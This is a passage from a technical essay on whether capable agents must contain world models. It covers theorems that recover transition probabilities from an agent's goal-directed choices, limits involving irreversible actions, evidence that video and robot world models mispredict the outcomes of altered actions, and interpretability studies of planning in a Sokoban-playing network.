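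### Reading a probability off a choice

Suppose a robot arm hovers over a block (state s). When it closes its gripper and lifts (action a), it ends up holding the block (state s′) with probability 0.3. Otherwise the block stays on the table. The arm can always put the block down and return to s.

We give the robot an either-or goal. It must try the lift 25 times and succeed either at most k times or more than k times. Each option also requires a different first move, say left for "at most k" and right for "more than k", so the first move shows which option the robot is pursuing.

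The number of successes X follows a binomial distribution with 25 trials. The robot's highest possible chance of success is P(X ≤ k) if it goes left and P(X > k) if it goes right. For k = 6, going left succeeds with probability 0.34, so it should go right. For k = 7, going left succeeds with probability 0.51, so it should go left. As k increases from 0, a perfect agent therefore switches from right to left at 7, which gives an estimate of 7/25 = 0.28, close to the true 0.3. The switch always comes at the median of X, which is within one of the mean, 25P.

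An agent with δ = 0.1 may choose either half when the two are almost equally likely, meaning that P(X ≤ k) lies between 0.474 and 0.526. Here that allows a mistake at k = 7 but not at k = 8, where the probability is 0.68, so the estimate is either 0.28 or 0.32. The general bound follows from Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how far the switch can be from the average. Each trial contributes two sub-goals, doing a in s and then landing in the right state, and the first move adds one more, so the 25 trials make a goal of depth 51.

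An observer can estimate the probability from the robot's first moves, without watching it lift anything, because those moves depend on what would happen if the robot performed a. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) showed that this estimate approximates P(s′ | s, do(a)), the kind of probability a planner needs, provided that the agent's choosing an action amounts to an intervention. Even an exact estimate can't determine what would have happened on a particular occasion if the robot had acted differently, for the same reason as in Balestriero and colleagues' example of the two worlds.

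### Rare outcomes and short-sighted agents

For n = 51 and δ = 0.1, the denominator of the bound is 50 × 0.9 = 45. If P = 0.5, the error is at most √(0.5/45) ≈ 0.105, which is a useful guarantee. If P = 0.01, the error is at most √(0.0198/45) ≈ 0.021, which is about twice P.

So the theorem hardly constrains rare outcomes. Suppose the gripper jams once in a hundred lifts, and the robot can free it again. The chance of no jams in 25 lifts is 0.99²⁵ ≈ 0.78, so the robot should choose "at most 0 jams", as it should if the gripper never jammed. An agent with δ = 0.1 must make the same choice for every jamming probability up to about 2.5%. Guaranteeing an estimate of the 1% probability to within half its value would require goals of depth 881, or 440 lifts. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that an imperfect agent, or one with limited goals, need not learn the rarest transitions. These may include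 the outcomes a planner most needs to avoid.

Theorem 2 covers agents that care only about the next step. To reach one of several states at the next step, an agent needs to know only which action is most likely to get it there. If all actions have the same effects, any choice is optimal, whatever the probabilities are. Such an agent's choices therefore place no bounds on any transition probability, and the agent doesn't need a world model.

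Agents with only one long-term goal need little more. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (Harwood, Faustino and Altair, 2026) calculates how much an optimal policy for a single reward function tells us about the transition function if we start out knowing nothing about it. With N states and m actions, the answer is exactly N log₂ m bits, the length of a list giving one action per state. For 20 states and 5 actions that is about 46 bits, while the full transition function has 1,900 independent probabilities. A Sokoban program that only plays to win has a single goal of this kind. To meet the conditions of Theorem 1, it would also have to push boxes on request to many positions that don't help it win.

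*Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* (Khetarpal, Comanici et al., 2026) proves a version of this result for agents that are competent with only some actions. The model that can be recovered from such an agent covers only "afforded" actions, which are those that reliably do what the agent intends in its current state. For example, picking up a block is afforded only when the gripper is next to it. An agent's competence at picking up blocks is therefore no evidence that it can predict what happens when it closes its gripper on empty air.

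### The experiment

Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the procedure in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, where each action had at most five possible outcomes. They trained agents on between 500 and 10,000 steps of random behaviour, with ten agents for each amount, and then queried them with goals of various depths. At depth 50, the average error in the recovered probabilities was 0.157 for the least trained agents and 0.034 for the most trained. Increasing the depth to 600 lowered these figures only to 0.155 and 0.031, so by then the agents' incomplete knowledge of the environment seems to have been limiting the accuracy.

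At every depth and every amount of training, the agents failed completely at some goals, so Theorem 1 gave no guarantee about them. The procedure still worked because the agents did well on average, and Nayebi later proved a version of the theorem that requires only good average performance. However, all these agents planned with an explicit learned model, which the procedure had no access to. The experiment shows that we can recover a model from an agent's choices, but it doesn't test whether an agent built without a model acquires one.

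### Why irreversible actions fall outside the proof

After each trial, the agent must return to s for the next one. In a communicating environment it can do so with probability 1, given unlimited time, so the successes follow a binomial distribution. But a communicating environment contains no irreversible actions.

The problem appears if we replace the block with a glass that breaks with probability p each time the robot lifts it. Once the glass has broken, the robot can't return to s, so a run of 25 trials is possible only if the glass survives the first 24. The probability of no breakages is (1 − p)²⁵, the probability of one breakage, on the last trial, is (1 − p)²⁴p, and two or more are impossible. For every k from 1 to 24, the robot should choose "at most k breakages" whatever p is. For k = 0, it compares 1 − p with p. From the answers to the 25 questions, we can therefore learn only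 whether the glass breaks more than half the time. A robot that breaks 1% of glasses would give the same answers as one that breaks 40%.

The corner push in Sokoban is an even worse case for the proof. The push is certain to leave the box stuck, so the agent can't try it a second time, and both halves of the goal have probability zero. Any first move then meets the condition on the failure rate. A capable agent may well have learned what the push does, but the proof gives no reason to think so.

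Richens and colleagues suggest that the risk of death might force an animal to get tasks like those in their proof right without practice, and so to learn a world model. But each task in the proof involves repeated trials, and the animal must survive each trial to attempt the next.

The proof also sets no limit on how long a return can take, so a spill that takes a century to clean up counts as reversible. For an agent with limited time, some actions that don't meet the strict definition of "irreversible" are still effectively final.

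### Random policies, hidden states and resets

Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extended the theorem to agents that choose at random. The extended theorem requires a failure rate below one half, because an agent that tosses a coin between the two halves of every goal achieves at least half the best possible success rate, yet its choices give no information about the environment. The guarantee is also weaker, with the maximum error rising from 0.105 to about 0.19 for 25 trials, δ = 0.1 and P = 0.5. For deterministic agents, simpler goals are enough, such as a choice between three successes in a row and five failures in a row, but these goals also require returning to s.

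Cifuentes's other extension, to agents that see only part of the state, holds even when all states look the same to the agent. The goals refer to the real states and have no deadline, so the agent can wander at random until it happens to have performed a in s 25 times. It may achieve the goal without being able to tell. It only has to get the first move right, and that move depends on P. Random wandering leads back to s only because the environment is communicating, which Cifuentes's proofs all assume. In Sokoban, random moves would soon leave a box stuck in a corner. Cifuentes adds that the result might fail if slow success counted for less.

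In *Goal-Optimal Agents Necessarily Learn Predictive World Models in POMDPs with episodic resets*, Goyal and Yadav use an outside reset, so the agent doesn't have to return to an earlier state by itself. After a restart, the same history can be recreated and the agent probed again. An approximate restart also works, but it adds a small, bounded error. This should cover actions that are irreversible only within an episode, like pushing a box into a corner in a Sokoban game with a restart button. It could also cover breaking a glass, if a laboratory has many identical glasses and can set up the same scene each time. But the argument still relies on repeated trials, so it doesn't apply to an action whose effects nobody can undo or recreate.

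### Betting on something that happens once

Nayebi comes closest to a result without return or reset. In a given situation, we name a sequence of actions and an event that might follow, such as "lift the glass" and "it breaks". The agent can bet on the event or take a lottery ticket that wins with a known probability λ. A perfect agent bets on the event whenever its probability is higher than λ. If we offer 20 lotteries, with λ = 0.025, 0.075 and so on up to 0.975, we can infer the event's probability to within 0.025 from the agent's choices. The lotteries replace the repeated trials, so the agent doesn't have to lift the glass more than once. The proof doesn't assume a communicating environment, and one of Nayebi's examples contains states that the agent can never leave.

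For imperfect agents, the average squared error of the estimates is at most

2δ̄ + 1/(4K²),

where K is the number of lotteries and δ̄ is the agent's average shortfall, relative to the best possible result, over all the bets. With K = 20 and δ̄ = 0.01, this allows a typical error of about 0.14.

The average can hide the cases that matter here. If irreversible actions make up 1% of the bets, an agent with δ̄ = 0.01 could be almost perfect on everything else and still always bet on breakages that never happen. The assumption is also very close to the conclusion. An agent that bets well on the consequences of an action must have good odds for that action, but the assumption that it bets well needs its own justification. The agent could have learned to bet well on reversible actions by practising, but each trial of an irreversible action may be its last. How an agent could become competent under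 those conditions is a problem for the theory of learning in environments with traps. None of these theorems shows that an agent that succeeds at ordinary tasks must know what irreversible actions would do.

### Whether a recoverable model is a representation

Richens and colleagues prove that the agent's policy encodes a world model. They say explicitly that they do not prove the agent uses this model to plan, and they make no deeper claim about what the agent knows.

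This caution is necessary because a lookup table could answer the same questions we asked the robot. In an environment with 20 states and 5 actions, there are 20 × 5 × 20 × 25 = 50,000 of these either-or questions. Someone with a good world model could work out the right first move for each, write the moves in a table, add directions for reaching every state, and delete the model. We could still recover the probabilities by finding where the entries switch from right to left. But no part of the table predicts a next state or compares two futures, since its author did that beforehand.

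The table contains information about the environment, because we can read its answers before any trial takes place. A pair of scales, by contrast, carries no information about an apple until somebody puts it in the pan, even though we can find the apple's weight by adding weights until the scales tip.

Some older results establish less than Theorem 1. Richens and colleagues point out that Conant and Ashby's "good regulator theorem", from 1970, shows only that a good controller's policy is deterministic, under strong assumptions, and that such a policy could be to do the same thing in every state. The theorem supposedly shows that anything that controls a system well must be a model of it. Leonard Savage's representation theorem lets us attribute beliefs and preferences to an agent whose choices are consistent enough, but those beliefs may be false, whereas Theorem 1 recovers the true transition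 probabilities.

Size is another reason to doubt that real agents work like lookup tables. Cifuentes notes that the number of goals grows doubly exponentially with depth, so no table could have an entry for each. An agent that is competent at all of them must compute its answers from something much smaller, and a transition function combined with a planner is an obvious candidate. This argument only makes that design plausible, since other compact procedures may exist. The recovery uses only a small subset of the goals, and a table could cover those.

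The method can also miss knowledge that an agent has. If an agent has an excellent model but plans badly, it fails the competence condition, and its choices may reveal little about what it has learned.

Recoverable information may be enough for someone outside the agent. Richens and colleagues hope that supervisors could extract a world model from an agent that understands its environment better than they do, and use it to check whether the agent's plans are safe. The gaps are a problem for this use because they involve rare and irreversible outcomes, which a supervisor would most want to check.

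For a planner to represent alternatives, its prediction for an action it rejects must help determine which action it takes. Changing only that prediction inside the agent should therefore sometimes change its choice. The lookup table contains no such prediction, but its outputs, and the probabilities we infer from them, could be identical to those of an agent that does. We therefore have to look inside an agent to tell which kind it is.

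## Whether trained models distinguish the outcomes of different actions

A planner's prediction for an action it rejects is useful only if it differs in the right way from the prediction for the action it takes. Many researchers doubt that learned models can do this. *Towards Interactive Video World Modeling* (2026), a survey of the field, says that current interactive models rely mainly on statistical correlations, so they can generate convincing futures in which actions have the wrong effects. The critics' concern is that a world model predicts whatever usually happened next in similar scenes, regardless of the action the planner proposes.

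Part of this criticism is about what any model can learn from logged data, which can be settled mathematically. The rest is about what trained networks have actually learned, which several groups have tested by giving them actions that the recorded agents didn't take.

### The environment, the agent and the two together

Baltieri, Torresan and colleagues point out in *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems* (2026) that the same log of actions and observations can yield models of different things. A model of the environment predicts the observations that would follow any sequence of actions. A model of the agent predicts what the agent will do, given what it observes. A joint model predicts the interaction as it actually ran, with actions and observations in a single stream, and takes no actions as input.

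These models can differ enormously in size. Baltieri and colleagues measure a model's size by its number of states, where two histories share a state if the model makes the same predictions after both. Their example is a machine with one hidden bit. "Reset" sets the bit by tossing a fair coin, and "hold" leaves it unchanged. After either action, a sensor reports the bit with a fixed probability of error, say 10%.

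Start with even odds on the bit and keep holding. Each report of 1 multiplies the odds that the bit is 1 by 0.9/0.1 = 9, and each report of 0 divides them by 9. After n holds with k reports of 1, the odds are therefore

9²ᵏ⁻ⁿ to 1.

They can reach 9, 81, 729 and so on without limit. If p is the probability that the bit is 1, the chance that the next hold brings a report of 1 is

0.9p + 0.1(1 − p) = 0.1 + 0.8p,

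which is different for every p. A model of the environment has to cope with any number of holds in a row, so it needs infinitely many states.

Suppose a simple controller operates the machine. It resets the machine, holds, holds once more if the sensor reports 1 after the first hold, and then starts again. Modeling the controller takes three states, one for each step of its routine. The joint model needs five: one before a reset, two before the first hold (where p is 0.9 or 0.1), and two before the second (where p is about 0.99 or 0.5). With these five states, it predicts the running system as well as any model could.

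Suppose someone overrides the controller just as it is about to reset, and holds instead. The probability of a report of 1 is then between 11% and 90%, depending on the earlier reports. The joint model has a single state for all these situations, so it can't give the right probability for each. Separate states wouldn't improve its predictions of the running system, because the controller always resets at this point and the earlier reports don't matter after a reset.

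Baltieri and colleagues call an action supported after a given history if it had a positive probability at that point in the original interaction. They define a restricted model that takes actions as input but outputs an error symbol for every unsupported one. They prove that the joint model completely determines this restricted model, which has at most one more state than the joint model, used to represent the error. In the example, the restricted model has six states. A compact model learned from logged data may therefore represent only what the agent's own behavior produced, even if it accepts any action as input and predicts held-out logs perfectly.

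The theorem is about the smallest models that suffice, and a trained network may store more. But it usually has no error symbol, so when given an unsupported action, it outputs a prediction that looks like any other.

### When the action input makes no difference

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models Dream of Success*, prove a related result for models that predict success or failure. Suppose the logs contain only one action for each situation x, so that the recorded action is always π(x). Take any model f(x, a), and define another by

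h(x) = f(x, π(x)),

which ignores the action. Training compares predictions with outcomes only at the recorded pairs of situation and action, and there f and h agree exactly. So for every model that uses the action, there is one that ignores it and fits the logs equally well. This needs no hidden common cause of the kind that confounds recorded actions.

Real logs are more varied, since two people rarely pick up a cup in quite the same way. But robot datasets consist mostly of successful demonstrations, so nearly all of the variation they contain ends in success. Yang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *MiraBench*, suggest how this could mislead a video model. They treat its prediction as a product of two factors:

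P(future | scene, action) ∝ P₁(future | scene) × P₂(future | scene, action).

Suppose the scene alone makes success 19 times as likely as failure, and the action favours failure by ten to one. Combining the two still makes success 1.9 times as likely as failure. An action that is certain to fail should outweigh any expectation based on the scene, but a model trained on almost no failures has had little opportunity to learn how much weight to give the action.

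More training on the same recordings doesn't show a model what different actions would have led to. *FutureWorlds* (Wu, Qian and colleagues, 2026) trains a robot model on "alternative futures", which are several predictions for one fixed sequence of actions, and rewards those closest to the recorded video. On three datasets, the system's 32-frame predictions had 9–21% less perceptual error than those of the best rival. But the training never changes the action for a given scene.

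### Success whatever the robot does

Yang and colleagues tested 12 versions of current video models. They took successful robot actions and altered them so that they should fail, for instance by weakening the grip, releasing the object early or tilting the wrist. Then they measured how often the predicted video showed a failure. They scored the videos with automated judges, which agreed with human annotators more than 85% of the time.

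When given altered actions, the six versions that take motor commands showed a failure in only 13–49% of cases. Extra training on successful demonstrations raised the share of ordinary tasks completed in the predicted videos of one of them, the smaller DreamDojo model, from 14% to 92%. But it lowered the share of altered actions for which the model showed a failure from 49% to 23%. A version of DreamDojo with seven times as many parameters showed a failure for only 13% of altered actions, with or without the extra training. Wan 2.1, a general video generator that takes its instructions as text, scored highest, at 87%. However, it completed only 58% of tasks when the instructions were good, so some of its score may come from failing regardless of the instruction.

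Yang and colleagues assumed that the altered actions in this test would fail and didn't carry them out, so some of the predicted successes they counted as errors may have been correct. When Xu and colleagues carried out the same kinds of alterations in a simulator, 1,196 out of 1,680 still succeeded. The proportion was probably lower in the earlier test, because Xu and colleagues deliberately included mild alterations.

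Xu and colleagues' own results don't have this weakness. They tested Cosmos Policy, a released robot model that also estimates how well a task will go, on 484 action sequences that had failed in the simulator. The model rated 79% of them above 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. The failed sequences averaged 0.601, and the successful sequences they came from averaged 0.603. When one success and one failure were picked at random, the model rated the success higher about half the time, no better than chance.

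A model can follow an action closely and still get its outcome wrong. In *DreamTrue*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) altered 160 recorded arm movements across 54 tasks. An early version of their model drew the arm as accurately on the altered paths as on the recorded ones. Yet 48% of the videos contained a visible error in how the robot and the objects interacted, such as an object rising with a gripper that had missed it. For the four rival models, the error rate ranged from 7.5% to 54%.

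Models that let a user move through a generated scene have a similar problem with simpler actions. *WorldMark* (2026) reports that some of them follow movement commands almost perfectly but barely respond to turning commands. The model with the best-looking pictures ranked last at moving in the commanded direction.

### Different outcomes that look the same

Sometimes two actions lead to very different outcomes that a camera can't tell apart. A robot pushes an object behind a screen, and either push leaves the picture unchanged, but after one of them the object is out of reach. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Learning Counterfactual World Models for Embodied Reasoning under Partial Observability*, use the term counterfactual collapse for a model that fails to keep such futures apart. Let Φ(h, α) be the latent summary that the model reaches by rolling out the actions α from history h, and let y(h,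 α) be the true outcome, such as the position of the hidden object. The model has collapsed two courses of action α and α′ if

distance between Φ(h, α) and Φ(h, α′) ≈ 0, although y(h, α) and y(h, α′) are far apart.

Training a model to predict images does little to stop it from merging two futures that look alike, because merging them barely increases its prediction error.

Zhou and Zhang measure this problem by comparing pairs of rollouts. Their separability score is the probability that a random pair with different outcomes is farther apart in the model than a random pair with the same outcome. A score of 0.5 is chance level, and 1 is perfect separation. They also add a term to the training loss that pushes rollouts with different outcomes apart, especially when they look alike, and pulls rollouts with the same outcome together.

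Compared with the best of five standard designs, this method raised success from 65.1% to 74.6% in a task with partly hidden objects, and from 67.3% to 78.9% in a maze whose corridors look the same. Separability scores rose from 0.71 to 0.84 in the first task and from 0.70 to 0.86 in the maze. Without the pairs chosen for looking alike, success fell to 67.5% and 69.1%, so most of the gain seems to depend on those pairs.

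Zhou and Zhang acknowledge that the comparison isn't quite fair. Their model was trained on outcome labels from the simulator's hidden state, and the five other models had no such labels, so some of the improvement may come from the extra information. Among those five, separability and success were strongly correlated (at least 0.94), but that is a trend across only five designs, and a design that is better in general would probably score higher on both. Zhou and Zhang trained every model from scratch, so their results don't show how the large pretrained video encoders in current robot models would score.

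### How planners find a model's mistakes

A model that is accurate on average can still lead a planner to choose a bad plan, because the planner picks the plan with the best predicted outcome, and that prediction may be the best because the model overestimated the plan.

Suppose a planner compares one familiar plan, which the model correctly values at 1, with 100 untried plans that are all worth 0. The model's errors on the untried plans are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so the largest is about 2.5 on average. The planner will almost always choose an untried plan, expect about 2.5, and get 0. With only ten untried plans, it would choose the familiar one about 18% of the time. Searching more plans with the same model therefore makes the result worse here.

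This is an extreme case, since in practice similar plans share many errors. But planners such as RoboJEPA's also concentrate their search around the best plans so far. If those plans scored well because of an error, the next batch is concentrated around that error. When a model has been trained on successes, its errors on unfamiliar actions overpredict success on average, which makes the planner more likely to choose those actions. In Sokoban, a model may be right about every push in the logs but wrongly predict a solved puzzle after one particular corner push. A planner that searches thousands of routes will find that push and choose it if it appears to save a few moves.

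Zhou and Zhang measured how often failures in a kitchen task occurred because the planner chose a future with a high predicted value but a low real one. In this task, early steps determine whether later ones are still possible. This error caused 18.4% of failed episodes with the best standard design, 9.7% with their own model, and 31.5% with a model trained mainly to reconstruct images.

One common defence against model errors is to penalise plans the model is uncertain about, or to keep the planner close to the recorded actions. Xu and colleagues point out that this caution is different from predicting outcomes correctly. A planner that avoids everything unfamiliar is safe from the model's worst errors, but it also gives up most of the alternatives a world model should let it consider.

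### Laws and cases

A model could predict the outcomes of actions outside its logs if it had learned the laws that govern them. *How Far is Video Generation from World Model* (Kang, Yue and colleagues, 2024) tested this with simulated videos of simple objects that move and collide according to classical mechanics. The models' predictions were perfect within the range of the training data, improved with scale on new combinations of familiar elements, and failed outside the range. The models seemed to copy the closest training example. Closeness depended most on colour, then on size, velocity and shape, although colour doesn't affect how an object moves. Those models are now two years old, but Zidan and colleagues conclude much the same about current video generators, which capture regularities, such as that objects generally fall, without following physical laws consistently.

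In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) looked for physical laws in a transformer trained on ten million simulated sequences of planets orbiting a sun. Its predictions explained more than 99.99% of the variance in the planets' positions. They then trained it a little further to output the force on each planet, and used a program to search for the formula that best fitted those outputs. In Newton's law, the force depends on both masses and the distance between them. The program found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and none was Newton's. One formula depended on a single mass and not on distance. When they gave a simpler learner the true masses, positions and velocities, the same procedure recovered Newton's law every time.

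We can predict where an undisturbed planet will be next year from Kepler's ellipses alone, but we need to know the forces to predict where it would go if something pushed it. A network could therefore forecast orbits very well and still be of no use to an agent that can fire a rocket. The experiment doesn't quite prove that this network has that limitation, because Vafa and colleagues tested what it learns easily from a few new examples and never tested it on a planet that had been pushed.

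When networks trained to predict Othello moves were then trained to reconstruct the board, the boards they produced were often wrong but allowed exactly the right set of next moves. The networks had apparently kept as much of the position as they needed to predict the next move. A planner needs to know more than which moves are available next. In Sokoban, for example, a player standing some way from a box has the same next moves whether the box is stuck in a corner or one square away from it, but only in the second case can the box still be moved.

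*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) shows that networks of this type can learn laws. Liu and colleagues changed the orbit experiment in three ways: the network predicted positions as continuous numbers, trained on slightly noisy histories, and could look back only at the immediate past. The first two changes led the network to fit ellipses, as Kepler did. With the third, it formed internal representations of Newtonian forces. None of these changes builds in gravity, though the third builds in the assumption that the recent past is enough to determine what comes next. The orbit data were enough to learn the law from, but training on them didn't guarantee that the network would learn it.

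### Training on actions that fail

If the problem is that logs lack certain actions, one remedy is to try those actions and record what happens. Xu and colleagues did this with the released robot models. They replayed a successful recording up to some moment, changed the actions from then on, and recorded the outcome in the simulator or on the robot. They then trained the models further on the resulting failures and successes, without changing their design or training objective.

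After the further training, Cosmos Policy overrated between 30% and 43% of the 484 failing sequences, depending on the training run, down from 80%. In the main run, the chance that it rated a random success above a random failure rose from 50% to 74%. Its predictions also became somewhat too pessimistic, and it wrongly predicted failure for 38% of the successes, up from 31%. The altered replays used in the further training came from other demonstrations, but most of the demonstrations behind these test sequences were in the original training data.

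The source of the failures also mattered. In a separate comparison, Xu and colleagues trained one model on 140 failures from altered recordings and another on 140 failures that occurred when the robot was following its own policy. The average ratings of successes and failures differed by 0.124 for the first model and 0.014 for the second. Each altered recording is identical to a successful one up to the change, so comparing the two shows the effect of the action. A robot's own failures usually differ from its successes from the first step. However, the two sets also contained different types of failure, and Xu and colleagues don't claim that the shared beginnings explain the whole difference between the models.

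The method also worked on a physical robot arm. In a task with a cup, an automatic measure classed the model's predictions for failing actions as successes in 27 of 30 cases after ordinary training and in 10 of 30 after training on altered actions. Three people judged some of the videos without knowing which model had made them. They saw a success in 8 of 15 cases for the original model, adapted to the scene, and in none for the retrained one.

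Li and colleagues improved their model without recording any new robot actions. People marked the visible errors in thousands of generated videos, a second network learned to recognise such errors, and reinforcement learning then trained the world model to avoid them. The share of altered actions whose videos showed an interaction error fell from 48% to 6%. This is a large improvement in plausibility, but nobody carried out the altered actions to check whether the videos matched the real outcomes. A video of the robot grasping a cup naturally would count as free of errors even if the real robot would have narrowly missed the cup.

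*Twin Rollouts* (2026) proposes a stricter test for interactive video models. Two rollouts share the same generated past and random numbers, then differ only in their actions from some moment on. Any difference between the rollouts that the actions couldn't have caused is a mistake by the model. Copying a simulator at the same moment shows what the other action really leads to, and training can then reward the model for matching that outcome. The random numbers are known because the model generated the past itself, so there is no need to infer them, which is difficult for a real event.

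Varied data can thus teach a model what other actions do, at least in simulators and for objects that a robot can safely drop. Random practice did the same in the experiment by Richens and colleagues. But better predictions haven't yet made robots more successful at their tasks. Cosmos Policy succeeded at about 97% of its tasks whether or not Xu and colleagues had trained it on altered actions. Using the retrained model to pick the best of several candidate actions brought no clear benefit. In another simulator, brief training on altered grasps lowered the robot's success at opening a drawer from 28 out of 30 attempts to 17.

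### Extrapolation is not the problem

Xing, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critiques of World Models*, argue that the main purpose of a world model is to simulate all the possibilities on which an agent could act. In their planning rule, the model receives a proposed action, written a′ to distinguish it from the action the agent actually takes. *World Models must live in Parallel Worlds* similarly calls for models to simulate "what if" scenarios, which it contrasts with mere pattern matching. Both papers' arguments concern what a world model should do, so they aren't evidence that current models do it.

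The contrast with pattern matching is misleading, though, because a model that took nothing from the past would have no basis for predicting anything. Xing and colleagues' examples are all extrapolations. For instance, a scuba diver who has never walked on the moon knows how a body moves when it weighs little, and this would help there because the mechanics are partly the same.

No Sokoban player in the logs has pushed a box into a bare corner, so a model has to extrapolate to predict the result. It could predict a solved puzzle, based on what players in similar positions usually achieved, or a stuck box, based on what other pushes did. Both extrapolations fit the logs perfectly, but only the second represents an alternative, because it carries over what the action does.

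The charge that many released models have carried over the wrong thing is correct, but models that learn from the past can avoid this. A model can also get it right for some groups of tasks and not for others. Xu and colleagues used altered recordings from only one of the four groups of tasks in their simulator, then tested the model on all four. In two of the other groups, its chance of correctly ranking successes above failures rose from 52% to 63% and from 47% to 59%. In the last group, which it had rated low from the start, it still predicted failure for nearly every sequence, so it overrated only 2.5% of the failures but also predicted failure for 99% of the successes.

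## Whether agents compare several futures before acting

A world model may correctly predict the result of every push available to an agent, but this is little use if the agent imagines only one. For example, the agent could predict that pushing a box left puts it on its target, then push it left without ever predicting what pushing it up would do.

The design of many planners shows whether they compare several futures before acting. RoboJEPA's planner and MuZero's tree search, for example, both compare many futures before each action. For language models and agents built without a world model, only experiments can show whether they do the same.

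### One simulation or several possibilities

Developmental psychologists have the same problem with children. In 2020 Leahy and Carey distinguished two ways of representing a possibility. Someone with a minimal representation simulates one outcome and takes it as fact. Someone with a modal representation marks the outcome as merely possible, and can therefore also keep in mind an outcome that is incompatible with it. For example, they can think that a ball might come out on the left and that it might come out on the right without contradicting themselves, even though it can't do both.

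The best-known test uses a tube shaped like an upside-down Y. An experimenter drops a ball into the top, and it falls out of one of the two exits at the bottom. A participant has to cover both exits to be sure of catching it. Redshaw and Suddendorf found in 2016 that two-year-olds and great apes tended to cover only one exit, while four-year-olds consistently covered both without being told to.

Suddendorf, Watson and colleagues (2020) gave three-year-olds some tubes in which something was certain to come out of both exits, and others in which it could come out of either. The children tended to cover both exits in the first case and only one in the second. The correct hand movements were the same in both cases, so the difficulty seems to lie in preparing for two outcomes when only one will happen, rather than in using both hands.

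A task with three cups allows a more precise prediction. One prize goes into a cup that stands alone, and another goes into one of a pair of cups, but the child can't see which. The child may then open one cup. The single cup always contains a prize, so a child who considers both possibilities for the pair should choose it every time. A child who picks at random should choose it a third of the time. Children between two and a half and three years old choose it half the time, as we would expect if they simulate only one outcome. In that simulation the second prize lands in a particular cup of the pair, so the child believes that two cups definitely contain prizes and has no reason to prefer either.

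Psychologists disagree about the age at which children can represent alternatives. Leahy and Carey, in *Modal concepts*, cite an experiment suggesting that even 14-month-olds prepare for several possible futures. They point out that neither that experiment nor the forked-tube experiment required participants to contrast the possible with the impossible.

A planner can compare many actions and still fail the tube task if its model predicts only one outcome for each action. Suppose a robot gets 1 for catching the ball and loses 0.1 for each exit it covers. The ball is equally likely to come out on either side, so covering one exit is worth 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 on average and covering both is worth 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. If the robot's model predicts only that the ball comes out on the left, the robot calculates 0.9 for covering the left exit, −0.1 for the right and 0.8 for both. It compares three futures,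 one for each action, and covers only the left exit, like a two-year-old. Comparing actions is therefore a separate ability from representing several possible outcomes of one action. Most experiments on trained networks are about comparing actions.

The tube alone would be a poor test for a machine, because a network trained on thousands of tubes would learn to cover both exits whether or not it represented any future. But researchers can read and change a network's internal activity, which they can't do with a child. To show that a network compares futures, they would need to find several incompatible futures represented in it before it acts, and show that changing one of them can change the action.

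### Rival routes in a Sokoban network

The clearest evidence comes from Sokoban. In 2019 Guez and colleagues introduced the Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), a network that takes in the board and outputs a move. Its memory is a stack of grids aligned with the board's squares, which it updates several times before each move. It learns from reward alone and has no built-in world model, yet it plays Sokoban better than MuZero.

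Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained such a network for 250 million moves and looked for plans in its memory. They gave each square two labels based on what the network did in the rest of the game: the direction from which the player would next step onto the square, and the direction in which the player would next push a box off it. Either label could be "never". They then fitted linear probes, simple formulas that predict a label from the memory at that square. These predicted the labels far better than similar probes given only the board. Each probe had just 160 adjustable numbers and could hardly have worked out the plan by itself, so the network had probably already computed most of it.

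Bush and colleagues read the labels across the whole board and usually found connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets over successive updates. In some puzzles, the network first planned an obvious route that was blocked, then replaced it with a longer one. The decoded plans also became more accurate when the researchers made the player stand still for five moves at the start.

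To test whether the plans affected the network's actions, the researchers designed puzzles with a short route and a long one. The network normally takes the short route. They altered its memory by adding the pattern for "never" along the short route and the pattern for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. When they did this in the last layer, the player took the long route in 98.8% of puzzles. In other puzzles, which offered two routes for a box, the network pushed the box along the longer one in 80.6% of cases. Random patterns of similar size led to the longer route in 27.8% of the player puzzles and 4.1% of the box puzzles.

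Changing the plan therefore changed the action. The probes are less clear about whether the network considered rival plans at once. A probe assigns only one direction to each square, so it can't show that a box might leave the same square in two directions. Routes that grow in parallel for different boxes may also all belong to one plan.

Later work on the network's wiring filled this gap. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) had already found a plan inside a DRC that predicted the network's moves about 50 steps ahead. It also reported that the player sometimes paces in circles at the start of a level, which gives the network more time to compute. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) then explained how the network builds its plans.

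The researchers found that individual grids in the memory, which they call path channels, store the plan directly. A high value at a square in a "down" channel means that a box on that square will go down. When they erased what 59 of these channels had carried over from earlier steps, the share of puzzles solved fell by 57.6%. Doing the same to the 37 other channels lowered it by 10.5%.

The connections between channels extend the routes. For example, activity at one square in a "right" channel spreads to the next square on the right, where a push would take the box. So the network has learned part of the transition function, although nobody trained it to predict anything. Walls and other obstacles add negative values, which spread back along a route and erase it.

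Taufeeque and colleagues then made a puzzle with two equally good routes, down and then right, or right and then down. At first, both routes were about equally active in the network. Channels for different directions inhibit each other at the same square, so the slightly stronger route suppressed the other within two steps. When the researchers cut the connections between the "down" and "right" channels, both routes stayed active. So the network held two incompatible futures at once, and the inhibition between them left only one. The same mechanism appeared in four other networks that they trained separately. In a further test on 10,000 moves, altering the box channels made the network take a different action chosen by the researchers 86.3% of the time.

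The comparison is crude, though. The network tends to take the route that first connects a box to a target, which favours short routes, but the channels don't record a route's length or how much reward it would bring. The researchers used this to make the network take the longer of two paths.

The network probably doesn't represent a disastrous push as a disaster either. Once a box is in a corner without a target, no route leads from it to a target, so no activation builds up in the channels to support the push. A network like this could avoid many irreversible mistakes without representing their consequences.

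### Two words for the end of a line

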